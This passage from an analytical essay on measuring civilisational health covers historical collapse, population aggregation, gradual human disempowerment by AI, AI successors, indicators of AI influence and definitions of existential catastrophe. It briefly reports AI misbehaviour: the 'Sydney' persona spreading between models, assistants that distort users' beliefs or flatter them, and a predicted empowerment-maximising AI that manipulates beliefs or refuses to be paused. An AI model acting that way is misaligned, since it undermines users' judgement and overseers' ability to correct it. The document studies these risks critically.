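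Skeletons give a different impression. Adult height indicates childhood health because hungry or sick children grow less. Koepke and Baten analysed 9,477 heights from 314 European sites and found that average height did not increase under the Roman Empire. Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*, reports that people in Italy had been getting taller before Rome's rise and that this growth then slowed dramatically. After the empire fell, he reports, skeletons across continental Europe became taller, and tooth decay and bone damage declined. He estimates that people under the empire were 8 cm shorter than they would have been if the earlier growth had continued, but nobody can check whether it would have continued without the empire.

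Kemp argues that collapse sometimes left ordinary people better off, and that historians missed this because the rich wrote the records and built the monuments. He calls societies such as Rome "Goliaths", collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. His case can be set out in four steps:

1. Most early states were predatory. Rome enslaved perhaps 100–200 million people over its history, and a review of 28 premodern states found inequality, on average, more than three quarters of the way to its theoretical maximum.
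2. When such a state fell, farmers kept grain that tax collectors would have taken, and could grow a wider range of food.
3. People left crowded cities, where disease spread easily, and scarce workers could bargain for better pay.
4. Ordinary people therefore often became healthier and less unequal, even as trade and monuments declined.

Kemp also gives the recent example of Somalia, where a dictatorship that could punish gossip with death collapsed in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30% and infant mortality by 24%. Most indicators improved relative to those of Somalia's more stable neighbours, although school enrolment and adult literacy got worse. These figures may be unreliable because the country had no central government. Even so, the example makes it hard to assume that people are always worse off without a state, especially a repressive one.

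The Roman evidence for Kemp's argument is weaker than it first looks, partly because health began to improve centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne in 476. In *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) studied skeletal data for some 10,000 people and found that health declined until the first century AD and improved after that. Health was worse when the population was larger and when wages and diets were better. Jongman and colleagues conclude that Romans' wealth harmed their health, mainly because dense settlement and trade spread disease. Crowding is part of Kemp's explanation too, but the pattern gives less support to the idea that people grew taller because they had escaped their rulers.

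Skeletal evidence is also subject to *survivor bias*. If famine and plague kill the weakest children, the remaining adults may be healthier on average although nobody's health has improved. Bone damage is also ambiguous, because an infection takes time to mark the skeleton, so an unmarked skeleton may belong to somebody who died quickly. Anthropologists call these problems the *osteological paradox*.

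Migration complicates both sides of the argument. Kemp points out that an emptying city may mean people moved rather than died. Syria's civil war killed around 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million, and many residents of Rome probably left when the free grain stopped. This is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates of ancient death tolls. But migration can also distort the evidence on height. Kemp says people beyond the empire's borders were taller. If some of them settled in former Roman provinces, the average height in local cemeteries would rise even if the existing inhabitants were no better fed.

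The samples are also thin. *Two Millennia of European History Written on Bones* (Turchin, 2026) describes 15,119 skeletons from more than a hundred sites, which would be about 750 per century for the whole of Europe if they were spread evenly over two thousand years. The historian Bret Devereaux warns in his blog series, ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), that burial customs may also have skewed the samples. Wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, so the Roman sample may lack the best-fed people, while the samples from before and after include them. Jongman and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it, but Devereaux thinks it could undermine the whole comparison. He considers a view like Kemp's plausible in principle but mostly contradicted by the archaeology.

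The bones and the pottery could both be accurate evidence. A Roman villager could have had better dishes and a drier house than her descendants, but been sicker as a child and grown up shorter. Both kinds of evidence concern how people lived, so choosing a human-centred measure would not settle whether her life was better. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh better housing against worse health, and how heavily to count slavery, which can't be inferred from roofs or average heights.

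Kemp does not recommend collapse today. He proposes a "Somalia-Denmark rule", under which a collapse does more harm the more helpful the state was and the more its citizens relied on it. Modern people also depend on supply systems that few of them could replace. Wheat, rice and maize provide about two thirds of the world's food energy, and most people no longer live on the land. Jehn (2025), in *The people's history of collapse*, notes that factories often hold less than a month's supply of critical components, and that floods in Thailand in 2011 closed factories on several continents. Jehn adds that even in Roman times, the loss of long-distance trade badly hurt regions that specialised in a few products and bought everything else. How a self-sufficient village fared after 476 is therefore poor evidence of how a city of ten million, with a few days' food in its shops, would fare now.

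### Totals and averages

Any single score for a population has to combine the scores of its members, usually by adding or averaging them. Suppose a town has 500 people whose lives score 8 and 500 whose lives score 4. The average is 6 and the total is 6,000. If an epidemic kills everyone who scores 4, the average rises to 8, although no one's life has improved. The total falls to 4,000, which reflects the loss.

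But a population can have a higher total even if everyone in it lives badly. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the extreme case the *Repugnant Conclusion* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Ten billion people whose lives each score 80 have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives each score 1, and are barely worth living, have a total of 1 trillion, so the second population ranks higher. Some philosophers accept this conclusion because the alternatives also have unpleasant implications, but few people would want a government to plan for it.

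The fixed-land model contains a small version of the same choice. A countryside with 100 workers producing 1 unit each has a higher total output but a lower average than one with 60 workers producing 1.23 units each. Someone who cared only about total output would prefer the crowded countryside, even if its people were always close to hunger.

Neither figure reflects how the population shrank. Plague could have reduced it in five years, or lower birth rates could have reduced it over a century without anyone dying early. If land and labour were the same at the end, the total and the average would be the same too. Jedwab and colleagues cite a calculation by David Weil and Joshua Wilde that poor countries today would be 26% richer per head with half their population. That might be an argument for family planning, but not for an epidemic.

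A practical measure can avoid this confusion by scoring deaths separately from the condition of the living. The model's plague would then be recorded as the death of 40% of the population, a 23% rise in output per survivor and a 26% fall in total output. Britain's risk register already has separate scales for deaths and economic cost. A society could also decide that no rise in survivors' incomes can make up for deaths above a stated number.

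It also helps to follow everyone alive at the start, including those who die. In the village of ten, that turns a 23% gain into a 26% loss, and a measure of remaining years of life would show an even larger loss. This approach doesn't settle whether a fall in births makes a civilisation less healthy, so population size needs its own entry. A separate score for deaths also doesn't determine how many deaths a society should accept to avoid some other harm, such as a generation of poverty.

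## When an economy can grow without people

After the Black Death, many workers could demand better pay because landowners still needed people to plough and reap. If the landowners had owned machines that did all the work, the survivors would have had nothing to bargain with, and output could have grown without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could put most of humanity in that position. They define gradual disempowerment as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Firms, officials and consumers would each hand a little more to AI because it did the job better or more cheaply, so this could happen without any AI system seizing power.

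The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
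5. A loss of influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently and perhaps so completely that they can't support themselves.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them, which history supports only in part. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers for almost everything but gave them no say. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate. The claim also has trouble explaining why most rich democracies look after pensioners well, even though pensioners do little paid work. A defender of the argument could reply that those democracies depend on workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No state has yet had to provide for a population in which hardly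 anyone was needed.

Parts of the argument are older. In 2002 Nick Bostrom included among existential risks a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values through evolutionary development. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he imagined a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings left to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland with no children. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which automated companies deal mainly with one another and have no commercial reason to protect people. This is close to the rivalry that Risk-First warns about. Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea from the economy to the state and culture. Their scenario also starts out milder than Bostrom's, since people may be alive, and even prosperous, for much of it.

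### How output and influence could separate

In today's economy people are the main workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP, and payments for labour at about 60%. Farmers and baristas supply coffee because people with wages want to drink it. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them their power to direct what the economy produces. Competition would make this hard to resist. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night, without minimum wages or social security contributions. A rival that insisted on human oversight would be slower. Students would also stop learning skills they expected AI to make worthless, which would speed up the replacement of human workers.

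The result could be *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich through benefits or shares but no longer decide what the economy is for. It could also be *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. GDP could grow quickly in both cases, and wages might not be much of a warning either. In the paper's simplified model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

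Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to run schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and policed the streets with machines would not need the public's cooperation. It might still hold elections while its ministers relied on AI to draft laws and explain them.

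Rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income, are the closest existing comparison. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about the Gulf states, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on public jobs, subsidies and services for citizens. Those citizens lack political power, so the Gulf is better evidence that people can live comfortably without influence than that they will be destitute. Norway, by contrast, was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is one. But its citizens continued to work and pay taxes, so it doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing them.

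The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, share and act on ideas, a creed could be terrible for people and still spread. One idea has already spread this way on a small scale, with only slight harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an unstable personality called Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney then entered the training data of later models, and users found they could easily get models from other companies to behave the same way.

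*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence for this is mixed. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one, and after three months found no measurable change in their political attitudes. The experiment was too short to rule out effects that take years to appear.

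The economy, the state and culture could in principle keep one another in check, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that power in one can also be used to influence the others, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public opinion. A remedy may also move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the loss of wages but makes them dependent on a government that no longer depends on them.

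A rough formula shows what is in dispute. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on some scale, and each point lost in one system causes k further points to be lost elsewhere:

Total loss = 10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 / (1 − k), for k between −1 and 1

If k is 0.5, the total loss is 20 points. If k reaches 1, the losses continue until no influence remains. If people notice the first loss and push back, k is negative, and at −0.5 the total loss is less than 7 points. Nobody has estimated k, and it probably differs between countries. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why k could be positive but don't show that it is close to 1.

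### Owners and their property

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people will still own the computers and robots. These owners could have AI invest their money. If AI systems earned wages, firms could make more copies of them until those wages barely covered the running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson concludes that economic power would become extremely concentrated, but that some people would still hold it.

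Kulveit's reply, *Also very rough response*, questions how secure this ownership would be. Investors find it hard to hold a share of the whole economy while new industries are replacing old ones. English landowners had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, but lost some of their share to manufacturers. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Another participant in the exchange remarks that a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

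Kulveit also notes that owners can keep their title but lose control. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of the King, who once had a real say in it but now has almost none. A critic in the same discussion objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. One was executed, another was deposed, and their successors gave up the rest of their power with those examples in mind. By this argument, powerful owners would notice a threat to their position and fight. But the commoners who took power from the kings had grown richer and better organised over centuries without anyone planning it, so gradual and violent change can both contribute to the same loss of power.

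Even secure property rights protect only people who have property, and the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. This makes the disagreement smaller than it looks for a human-centred measure of civilisational health. If a few thousand owners kept control and eight billion people lost it, humanity would not have been disempowered in the strict sense, but a measure that counted each person's influence would still fall almost to zero.

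Another reply is that total wealth could grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Let Y be total output and s the share that goes to ordinary people, with the rest going to AI systems or a few owners. Ordinary people's income is s × Y. If Y grows by 20% a year and s falls by 10% a year, their income still grows by 8% a year, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. With these invented rates, and ordinary people receiving all the income at the start, twenty years would look like this:

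| | At the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 3,834 |
| Ordinary people's share | 100% | 12% |
| Ordinary people's income | 100 | 466 |
| Ordinary people's share of land | 100% | 12% |

The last row assumes that land goes to the highest bidder and that everyone, human or not, spends the same fraction of income on it. People could buy nearly five times as many manufactured goods but would have only an eighth of the land. The reply therefore works well for goods that factories can multiply but badly for anything in fixed supply. A society that relied on this reply would need to guarantee people enough land, food and energy directly, because a rising income would not ensure them.

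### Loyal AI and democratic resistance

Davidson also thinks the argument depends on AI being *misaligned*, meaning that it doesn't do what people intend. With truthful AI advisers, presidents and company heads would learn that they were about to lose control. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and AI could help them keep it. He guesses that total human disempowerment with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, though neither man derived his number from data.

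Much depends on whom the AI is aligned to. According to Kulveit, if a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, elected politicians may end up approving decisions they had no part in, but if the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson answers that officials would foresee this and change the AI's goals. This is plausible for an obvious change, but less so for many small ones that each save time.

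Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, suggests that governments make AI developers give other companies enough access to adapt the models to different users' interests. Ordinary users would then not have to rely on an AI adviser whose loyalties the developer had chosen. This would help people understand what was happening to them, but it would not give them any bargaining power, and they would still need institutions that had to respond to them.

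Loyal AI could also weaken the people it serves. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), citizens who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. The paper recommends that AI offer several options instead of one and that citizens be free not to use it. But people might not choose such a system. In Davidson's strongest version of the argument he criticises, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, and companies compete to supply it. People who insist on the truth then use AI less and found fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks.

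Voters might stop the process before it got that far. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of legal company for AI agents, relies on this defence. People could still vote to regulate AI and to support anyone who lost a job to automation. Unlike a coup, a slow danger also leaves time to learn and respond.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological version of this objection. He criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the process, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. Predictions can change outcomes when people act on them, so a false rumour can ruin a sound bank, and a prediction of disempowerment could provoke the resistance that prevents it.

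This is a strong objection to treating the scenario as a forecast, but a weaker reason to relax. Workers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries won votes, pensions and shorter hours partly by striking, and governments made concessions partly because they needed soldiers and taxes. AI threatens these sources of pressure, so a society would need to adapt while people still had them. A country that protected human roles might also fall behind one that did not. Democracies are not starting from a strong position either. Marktanner (2026) cites the latest report from the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with nearly a quarter of countries becoming more autocratic. Jedlička does not expect a smooth adjustment either. He thinks the mere prospect of very advanced AI could set off severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

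### Whether influence matters in itself

Davidson asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might run things better. Adults don't let a ten-year-old make big decisions, and he thinks the gap between human and AI judgement may one day be similar. Someone who values influence only because it protects welfare should accept this if the AI is reliable enough. Kulveit and colleagues disagree. They write that even if living standards never fell, humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose.

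Delegation by itself doesn't seem to be the problem. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut has given up nothing important, because she chose the surgeon and could have left. The comfortable subjects of the unaccountable council described earlier can neither choose it nor leave. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A society could therefore hand a great deal of work to AI and stay healthy in this respect, as long as it could take the work back.

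This suggests defining influence as how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different. A woman who has AI design her house may then have more influence over it than one who accepts a builder's standard plan, even though the AI does nearly all the drawing. But the definition doesn't account for AI also shaping what people want, in which case outcomes could exactly match wishes that didn't originate with the people themselves. A fuller assessment would have to look at how people form their wishes, which is much harder to observe.

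In practice, people who value influence for its own sake and people who value it as protection can mostly agree to include it in a definition of civilisational health. They would disagree about including it only if something else could guarantee welfare for as long as people lived, and nobody has explained how to enforce such a guarantee on behalf of people with no power. They may still disagree about how much welfare to give up for influence. A single score would hide who has influence and which decisions they can contest, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn about their own scale from 0 to 1.

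### A civilisation of AI successors

Some people would not regard the end of human influence as a loss if AI successors flourished. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's "mind children" in 1988. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed us and that we should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement, reaches a similar conclusion from its belief in growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the movement's view as being that everything good comes from growth, and that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards without limit. O'Neill and colleagues reply that an AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too, possibly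 at humanity's expense.

The best case for successors concerns their welfare. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if we could bring about much better lives in the future by making a small sacrifice, we would have strong reason to do it, even if those lives belonged to artificial beings. Pain is bad and joy is good whoever feels them. If AI systems can feel them, a measure of health that counted only humans would resemble older measures that counted only citizens or only men. Parents already expect their children to replace them and to hold different values. Artificial beings might also suffer less than people do, and live in places where people can't survive.

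This case depends on the successors having experiences. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those properties. The theories may be wrong. Asking the systems doesn't settle the matter, because a model trained on human writing can produce fluent descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any.

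An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the future is worth 1 if humans continue, 10 if conscious successors replace them and 0 if the successors feel nothing. With a 30% chance that the successors are conscious, replacing humans now has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than the 1 from keeping them. But if humanity could find out whether the successors were conscious before choosing, the expected value would be (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 1) = 3.7. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces that value by more than 0.7, and replacement is much harder to undo than a delay. The calculation omits the possibility that the successors are conscious and miserable, and the option of humans and AI coexisting.

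Another objection is about fairness, since parents don't usually have to be pushed out of their homes before their children can be born. Shiller's condition that we should lose little would rule out starving people of land and energy to make room for machines. Gradual disempowerment also gives no reason to expect successors worth having. The systems that took over would be the ones that won customers, contracts and wars, and winning those is no evidence that their lives would be good. Anybody persuaded by the argument from welfare should want a measure that still counts human welfare and, once there is evidence of AI welfare, counts that directly too.

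### Measuring influence

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content people still create. Political indicators could include the complexity of new laws, which may indicate whether citizens can understand them, and the use of AI in courts and policing. Researchers would also have to work out how to tell helpful assistance from displacement and when a loss of influence becomes critical.

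*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition, even for military AI, and that people might not detect it until they had ceded their authority. Anyone choosing indicators also has to allow for important things that are hard to count, and for governments that might prefer not to publish evidence that their citizens are losing power.

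Some work has begun. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is designed to gather indicators of AI's role in economic, cultural and social life. AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make* (2026) proposes a measure based on whether people can follow a decision, make it without AI, and affect the result. The plan is to test how often AI systems make mistakes or encourage reliance under conditions such as time pressure, record how often people actually give way to them, and multiply severity by frequency.

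*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is more ambitious. It defines a mathematical measure of each person's power and adds up the scores, giving great weight to the least powerful, so that an AI system could try to raise the total. The analysis also predicts that an AI pursuing this goal might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. These side effects are a reason to use such a score to check on AI systems before anyone gives it to one as a goal.

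Labour's share of income is the easiest candidate measure to obtain. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable for over a century. A narrower official series, for non-farm business, fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, before firms had generative AI, so a fall doesn't show that AI is responsible. A fall also need not mean a loss of influence if workers own part of the firms that replace them. A steady share offers little reassurance, since wages might hold up until automation was nearly complete.

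Employment figures measure people's influence even less directly, because even a perfect count of jobs would not show whether the people who still had them were making the decisions. Studies of AI's effect on employment can also seem to conflict. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in eleven Danish occupations, although many workers used them. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of older colleagues. Both results could be right, because firms may stop hiring beginners before they cut anybody's pay. Both studies also cover AI systems that newer ones have since surpassed.

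Adoption has a similar weakness. AHA Labs reported in 2026 that more than 56% of workers use AI at work, while only 22% feel confident judging the quality of its output. AHA Labs is seeking funding to study this problem, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, the gap between them is more worrying than the level of adoption, because people who can't judge an answer can't do much to correct it.

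The share of work done by AI depends on what counts as work, so it is a less direct measure than it sounds. Suppose a programmer decides what to build and AI writes nearly all the code, while a loan officer writes every letter himself but follows an AI system's verdict on every applicant. Counting words written would put AI's share near 100% for the programmer and at zero for the loan officer, even though only the programmer still makes the important decisions.

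*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but these became more common over time. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, so customer satisfaction would be a poor safeguard. Because the study measured only the potential for harm, and only in one company's product, it can't show whether people as a whole are losing power. But it suggests how they could. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI distorts a team's values, important work could drift away from what people want long before AI does that work unaided.

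The share of decisions made without human review would be a better indicator than any of these, but governments and firms don't publish it regularly, and they could easily make it look good by counting cursory reviews. An official who must approve 500 decisions an hour has about seven seconds for each. A better test would be to plant known errors among the decisions, count how many the reviewers catch, and check whether the organisation acts on their objections.

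## Survival, the distant future and the price of growth

Two hypothetical worlds have the same incomes, life expectancy and freedoms, and their people have an equal say in public decisions. The chance that something will kill everybody in a given year is 1% in the first world and 0.01% in the second. The first therefore has a 37% chance of lasting another century and the second a 99% chance, yet they score the same on every measure of present condition. They may also be changing in the same direction, since the first world could keep improving until the year it ended.

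The worlds differ in the most extreme form of what the first section called capacity. This form is especially hard to observe because no civilisation can learn from its own past extinctions the way a country can learn from its past floods.

Economists can allow for survival by adding a term to their formula for social welfare. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, does this. In yearly steps, the formula is:

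W = expected sum, over every future year t, of u(cₜ) × Sₜ / (1 + ρ)^t

Here cₜ is consumption in year t, u is the well-being it provides and ρ is the discount rate. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a war or a depression, c falls and later recovers. After extinction, S stays at 0 because nobody is left to repair the damage, and the good years are lost along with the bad.

The discount rate determines how much those later years matter. Economists often use 3–5% a year. At 5%, as Leigh points out, the lives of 8 billion people 500 years from now would together count for less than one life today. Discounting at that rate makes sense for comparing streams of income, but few people would accept it for comparing lives. The choice of ρ is therefore part of the measure, as is the time horizon, which determined whether a financial crisis outranked extinction.

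### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, probably the most cited, keeps the two outcomes in his 2002 version, in which intelligent life from Earth either dies out too early or permanently and drastically loses its potential for "desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, doesn't mention extinction because extinction would destroy that potential anyway. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's intelligent life from Earth, although the word seems to rule out machines. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed a different test, the loss of a large fraction of expected value. All three definitions rely on some view of what a desirable future would be, which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised.

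Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone, although that would be simpler. Humanity must die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so the definition would have to specify premature extinction. Humans could also evolve into another species, or be replaced by other intelligent and sentient beings, without any great loss from an impartial point of view. And some disasters that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship, could be almost as bad as extinction.

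Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event about as bad or worse. This works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that people who never exist can't be worse off. Others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Both groups might still regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, but they would need a different benchmark.

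The definitions also differ in when an event is judged. Under an after-the-event definition, whether an event was a catastrophe depends on how much value it actually destroyed, so nobody can be certain at the time. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road, and this small delay changes which people are later born, including one who founds a permanent dictatorship a century later. Oddly, helping the stranger was then arguably an existential catastrophe.

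A before-the-event definition uses expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The walk across the road had no predictable effect on that average, so it doesn't count. This kind of definition is more useful to risk managers because they have to act before they know how things turn out.

"Potential" can also be ambiguous. It could mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a case she calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 0, and people would have been sure of a free future without the takeover.

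| What the definition looks at | Value after the takeover | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | No |
| Expected value of the future | 1 | Yes |
| Value that in fact results | 0 or 100 | Yes, unless people escape |

Greaves thinks that such a takeover should count, and a risk manager has good reason to agree, since a 1% chance of escape barely reduces the expected loss. She concludes that "potential" should mean expected value, which makes the two approaches equivalent. She would call an actual escape an *existential eucatastrophe*, Ord and Cotton-Barratt's name for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

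Ord has also considered defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves objects that this would leave out many cases that worry people. A permanent dictatorship, for example, is frightening because humanity would not be following anything like the best course.

News alone can lower expected value. Suppose a regime has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and people find out ten years later. Their hopes collapse when they find out, but the loss happened when the regime took control. Greaves deals with this by asking what an event would cause instead of what it would reveal. A measure of civilisational health needs the same distinction, or it could treat an honest report of decline as the cause of the decline.

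Another choice is whether the definition should require the loss to be permanent. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment during this century, after which everything returns to normal. This could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would, so a definition based only on expected value would include it. Bostrom's definition would exclude it because humanity's potential recovers. Greaves sees some advantage in excluding such unrealistic cases, since it keeps attention on the permanent losses that people fear.

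### Better and worse ways to survive

These definitions all divide futures into catastrophes and everything else. Bostrom has suggested that people who want to do the most good impartially use a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that following this rule can lead to harmful decisions.

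Its main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would make the world less diverse and more authoritarian, which would reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because only the first effect matters.

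The paper separates the two effects with a formula:

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The letter x marks the action and b marks the baseline of doing nothing. The first product is the *existential impact* and the second is the *trajectory impact*. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the example gives:

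(1.00 − 0.99) × 100 + 1.00 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy and considers three reasons to believe it. Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is right and do it. Value might have an upper limit that many different futures would come close to. Or the best uses of resources might be so much better than the others that a future without them would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

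The first reason is doubtful because people can learn what is right and still not care. An immortal dictator could even avoid studying ethics for fear of changing his mind. The second reason is more attractive. Hardly anyone would give up a world of a hundred billion people living in freedom and peace, with very little suffering, for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. This suggests that such a world is already close to the best possible. But even if value has an upper limit, that gives no reason to think that an oppressive civilisation comes close to it.

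The paper also rejects the third reason and makes two further arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may divide up the future's resources, so that some are used well and others wasted. The second is that people are unsure which moral view is correct. If a future would be excellent on one view and nearly worthless on another, someone who finds the two equally plausible should give it a middling value.

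A defender of Maxipok could better answer the world government example by arguing that bad institutions, unlike extinction, eventually end. If the 5% loss lasted for only a tenth of humanity's future, it would reduce the total by about 0.5%, and forming the government would be the right decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that values, institutions and the distribution of power might become fixed indefinitely this century, particularly if control passes to AI. That is possible, but no government has yet lasted for more than a small fraction of human history, so a risk manager should be more confident that extinction is permanent than that any other loss is.

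The argument is still a reason not to use the probability of survival as the only measure of a civilisation's future. The comfortable society ruled by an unaccountable council might be as likely to survive as its free counterpart.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

If a technology could bring great wealth but also threatens human survival, how much risk to accept depends on how we measure civilisational health. The following calculation uses invented figures to illustrate this, and does not estimate any real risk or recommend taking one.

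Suppose that a new technology would multiply everybody's consumption by ten for good. Using it carries a one-off risk, d, of human extinction. Death scores 0, and a year of life with consumption c scores:

u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or 6 + ln c when γ = 1

Present consumption is 1, so u(1) = 6. γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to u. When γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and growth can never add more than 1 in total to the original 6.

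A society should accept the technology if (1 − d) × u(10) is at least 6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/u(10). The last column applies the same rule to unlimited consumption.

| Measure | Score at ten times present consumption | Highest acceptable d | Highest acceptable d for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 10 (now 1) | 90% | 100% |
| Welfare, γ = 1 | 8.30 | 28% | 100% |
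| Welfare, γ = 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| Welfare, γ = 3 | 6.50 | 8% | 8% |

If only output is measured, a 90% risk of extinction is acceptable, because a 10% chance of ten times the output has the same expected value as present output. The acceptable risk is much lower under the welfare measures, because they also include the value of being alive. It still varies widely between those measures, although every row describes the same technology and danger.

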